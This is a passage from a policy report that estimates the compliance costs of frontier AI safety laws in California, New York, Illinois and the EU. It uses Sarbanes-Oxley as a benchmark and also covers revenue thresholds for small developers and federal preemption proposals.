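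The committee also reported a cost of $2.5 million for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but this cost is unrelated to checking developers. It could not estimate the cost of whistleblower cases or court time, though court time costs about $1,000 an hour per courtroom.

A regulator that certified developers would cost far more than SB 53. In a required review in January 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) and California's Department of Finance expected a proposed ballot initiative for a state AI safety commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. The commission would review companies' plans, issue yearly certificates and sometimes delay an expansion of a system's capabilities. Some of the difference in cost comes from the commission's wider job, which would include dealing with workforce displacement.

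Companies would generally pay for the commission through fees, including a yearly charge of up to 0.5 percent of their California revenue. A company with $500 million in California revenue could owe $2.5 million a year. SB 1047 would also have charged developers fees for a new state office, but amendments in August 2024 removed both the office and the fees, as successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show. Under SB 53, California taxpayers cover the state's costs, while New York charges large developers for its new office. The sums are small either way. If ten developers shared the California department's $2 million, each would pay $200,000.

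### Estimates for other kinds of AI law

The larger cost estimates in this debate often concern laws on how organizations use AI. A California Senate committee estimated that one bill, AB 1018, could cost state and local agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year, StateScoop reported. But that bill covers automated decisions about housing, jobs, health care and other services, so it would affect many public bodies.

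AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) uses benchmarks from California privacy rules and the regulations implementing President Biden's AI order, and concludes that compliance could cost billions of dollars across the economy. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites the Chamber's own analysis of what Colorado's AI law would cost if it applied nationwide. That law, too, mainly covers the use of AI in important decisions.

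The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained that supporters of regulating models directly say this approach concentrates the burden on developers and leaves users freer. Paperwork alone could hardly cost the economy billions when there are only a handful of large developers to regulate. A law that delayed or prevented useful models could cost that much, but anyone estimating the cost would have to show how long the delay was and what people lost because of it.

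The European Commission published its own estimates with the proposed AI Act in 2021, using a study it had commissioned from two consultancies and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies. For an average high-risk system worth €170,000, it expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. A company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up and about €71,400 a year maintaining it. The Commission wanted the law to pass, so it had an interest in a low estimate.

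That July, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organization receives money from technology companies, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers behind the Commission's study objected that the think tank had applied their cost figures too widely. The highest figures were for companies that were not already doing any of the required work, and most AI systems would not count as high-risk.

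Neither estimate is very useful for frontier models. The 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models; legislators added those duties later. A percentage of the value of a €170,000 product is also a poor basis for estimating the cost of testing whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley cost

The costs that companies paid under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act offer a comparison. An officer's signature costs almost nothing, but a careful officer will want staff to check the accounts first. Section 404 adds a more expensive duty, requiring managers to assess the company's internal controls over its accounts every year. Section 404(b) also requires an outside auditor to give its own opinion on those controls.

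In 2003, the SEC expected the managers' part of section 404 to cost an average of about $91,000 a year per company, excluding the auditor's fees. Two years later, Financial Executives International, an association of finance officers, surveyed 217 companies with average revenue of about $5 billion and found that they had spent an average of $4.36 million on section 404 in the first year. The figures are not directly comparable, because the second includes auditors' fees and comes from large companies whose executives disliked the rule. Even allowing for that, the SEC's estimate was much too low.

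In 2007, regulators let auditors concentrate on the controls most likely to fail. The SEC's 2009 study found that the average compliance cost for companies with an auditor's opinion fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million after the change, though companies and auditors had also gained experience by then.

Small companies paid more in audit fees relative to their revenue. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that the smallest public companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth more than $1 billion. These are total audit fees, so section 404 does not explain the whole gap.

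In 2010, Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly traded stock from having to get the auditor's opinion, but their officers still have to sign the certificates. Companies that lose the exemption offer a way to isolate the auditor's part of the cost. In 2025, the GAO found that their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year they lost it.

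Illinois's AI audits may follow a similar path and cost more at first, while auditors work out what to examine. The SEC's average of $2.33 million is a rough benchmark for the yearly cost of a compliance program with an outside audit. That is 2.3 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run, slightly less than 0.5 percent of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and about 0.01 percent for one with $20 billion.

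An AI safety audit could easily cost more than that, because few people can judge tests for biological risks. At $10 million a year, the program would cost the smallest company that counts as a large developer 2 percent of its revenue. That would be a serious expense for a company making a loss, but less than half of the $22 million in profit that eight more days of testing would postpone in the earlier example.

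### Thresholds and small developers

Legislators responded to complaints about the burden on small companies. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) proposed limiting the bill's duties to developers with annual revenue above $100 million, to avoid overburdening startups. Audits would not begin until 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. By September, according to a later analysis by the same committee, the threshold for most duties had risen to $500 million and the audit requirement had been removed.

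A frontier developer below the $500 million revenue threshold still has some reporting duties but avoids the most expensive work. A company whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million has to start that work the following year. If the work cost as much as average Sarbanes-Oxley compliance, it would take up less than half a percent of the company's revenue.

Revenue can be a poor measure of what a developer can afford. SB 53 would exempt a startup with no sales from the safety framework, even if it had raised $5 billion and trained a very powerful model. SB 1047 would have covered that startup because its threshold depended on training costs. SB 53 does count affiliates' revenue, so a large company cannot avoid its duties by moving its AI work to a small subsidiary.

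Critics say that thresholds don't fully protect small companies, because large developers can pass costs on to them. A developer might raise its prices, or require a startup that uses its model to report incidents and pay for some legal claims. The final text of SB 1047 would have voided contracts that shifted the developer's liability, but it could not have stopped a general price increase. But a developer with thousands of business customers could cover compliance costs of $2.33 million a year with a small price increase.

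The argument about open models is stronger. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider harm from modified copies of their models as well as from the originals. A developer that could not control those copies might have decided not to release the model's weights, and startups that relied on free models would then have had to pay for commercial ones. The Assembly privacy committee replied that developers would have to be able to shut down only those copies that they controlled. That addressed the fear of a compulsory "kill switch", but developers would still have had to worry about liability for copies they did not control.

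SB 53 has no comparable general duty to prevent harm from modified copies. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer unless its own training uses enough computing power to meet the threshold, which few small companies could afford. In the EU, a company with 20 employees that sells hiring software can owe the full set of duties for a high-risk system, because those duties depend on what the software does.

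### Complying with several state laws

A developer that operates nationwide has to follow the laws of California, New York and Illinois at once. In July 2025, this looked likely to be expensive because the bills then under discussion differed. New York's would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, while California's focused on transparency and whistleblowers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

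The laws have since become much more alike. *The new frontier*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says New York's March 2026 amendment brought its law "neatly into alignment" with California's, though some differences remain. Mondaq advises developers that a single compliance program can cover all three states. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) also describes the laws as similar. Law firms and accountants earn money from complicated rules, so their agreement that the laws are similar is fairly convincing.

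A developer can use one plan for all three states by following the strictest version of each rule, such as New York's requirement for detail and the 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The second and third laws then add little to its costs, apart from New York's fees and the Illinois audits. OpenAI has already published a Frontier Governance Framework written to match the three states' requirements, which it released on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315.

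Using one plan increases the cost of a mistake but adds no cost for a developer whose announcement is accurate. If a developer falsely announces that it followed the plan, it may break the law in all three states, and each Attorney General could seek a separate penalty.

Developers may also be able to reuse much of their compliance work abroad. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice also calls for a safety framework, though a European version may need more supporting evidence.

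### Federal proposals to replace state laws

President Trump wants a single federal standard. *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, from the UC Davis Graduate School of Management, summarizes his order's claim that 50 different regimes would make compliance harder, especially for startups. Crenshaw adds that state legislators introduced more than 1,100 AI-related bills in 2025. But most bills never become law, and AI bills cover many subjects. The three frontier laws are similar to each other and exempt startups from most of their requirements, so they are weak evidence that differing state laws make compliance expensive.

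*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for Andreessen Horowitz, makes a constitutional version of the argument: many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, risk imposing out-of-state costs that far outweigh their local benefits. Developers everywhere bear the cost of California's law. But its benefits also cross state borders, since if it helped prevent an engineered pandemic, people outside California would be protected too.

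In March 2026, the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome" federal standard that would override state laws. Congress had already failed twice to pass such a measure (Hayden, *Patchwork or Consensus?*, 2026). In June, OpenAI proposed its own plan, which it called "reverse federalism". According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Congress would write the main state laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, into federal law and then bar states from regulating separately. The plan would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, shifting some of the cost of oversight to federal taxpayers.

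Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft the same week, apparently the one described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Trahan's later outline would let stricter state laws stand.

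A federal law modeled on the three state laws would save large developers little at first. They would have fewer forms to file and fewer officials to deal with, but they would still need to write the plan, run the tests and, if Congress copied Illinois, pay for the audit. They would benefit more from knowing that a fourth state could not impose very different requirements. The downside for everyone else is that states could no longer try stricter rules. If Congress had frozen California's requirements in 2025, Illinois could not have added its audits.
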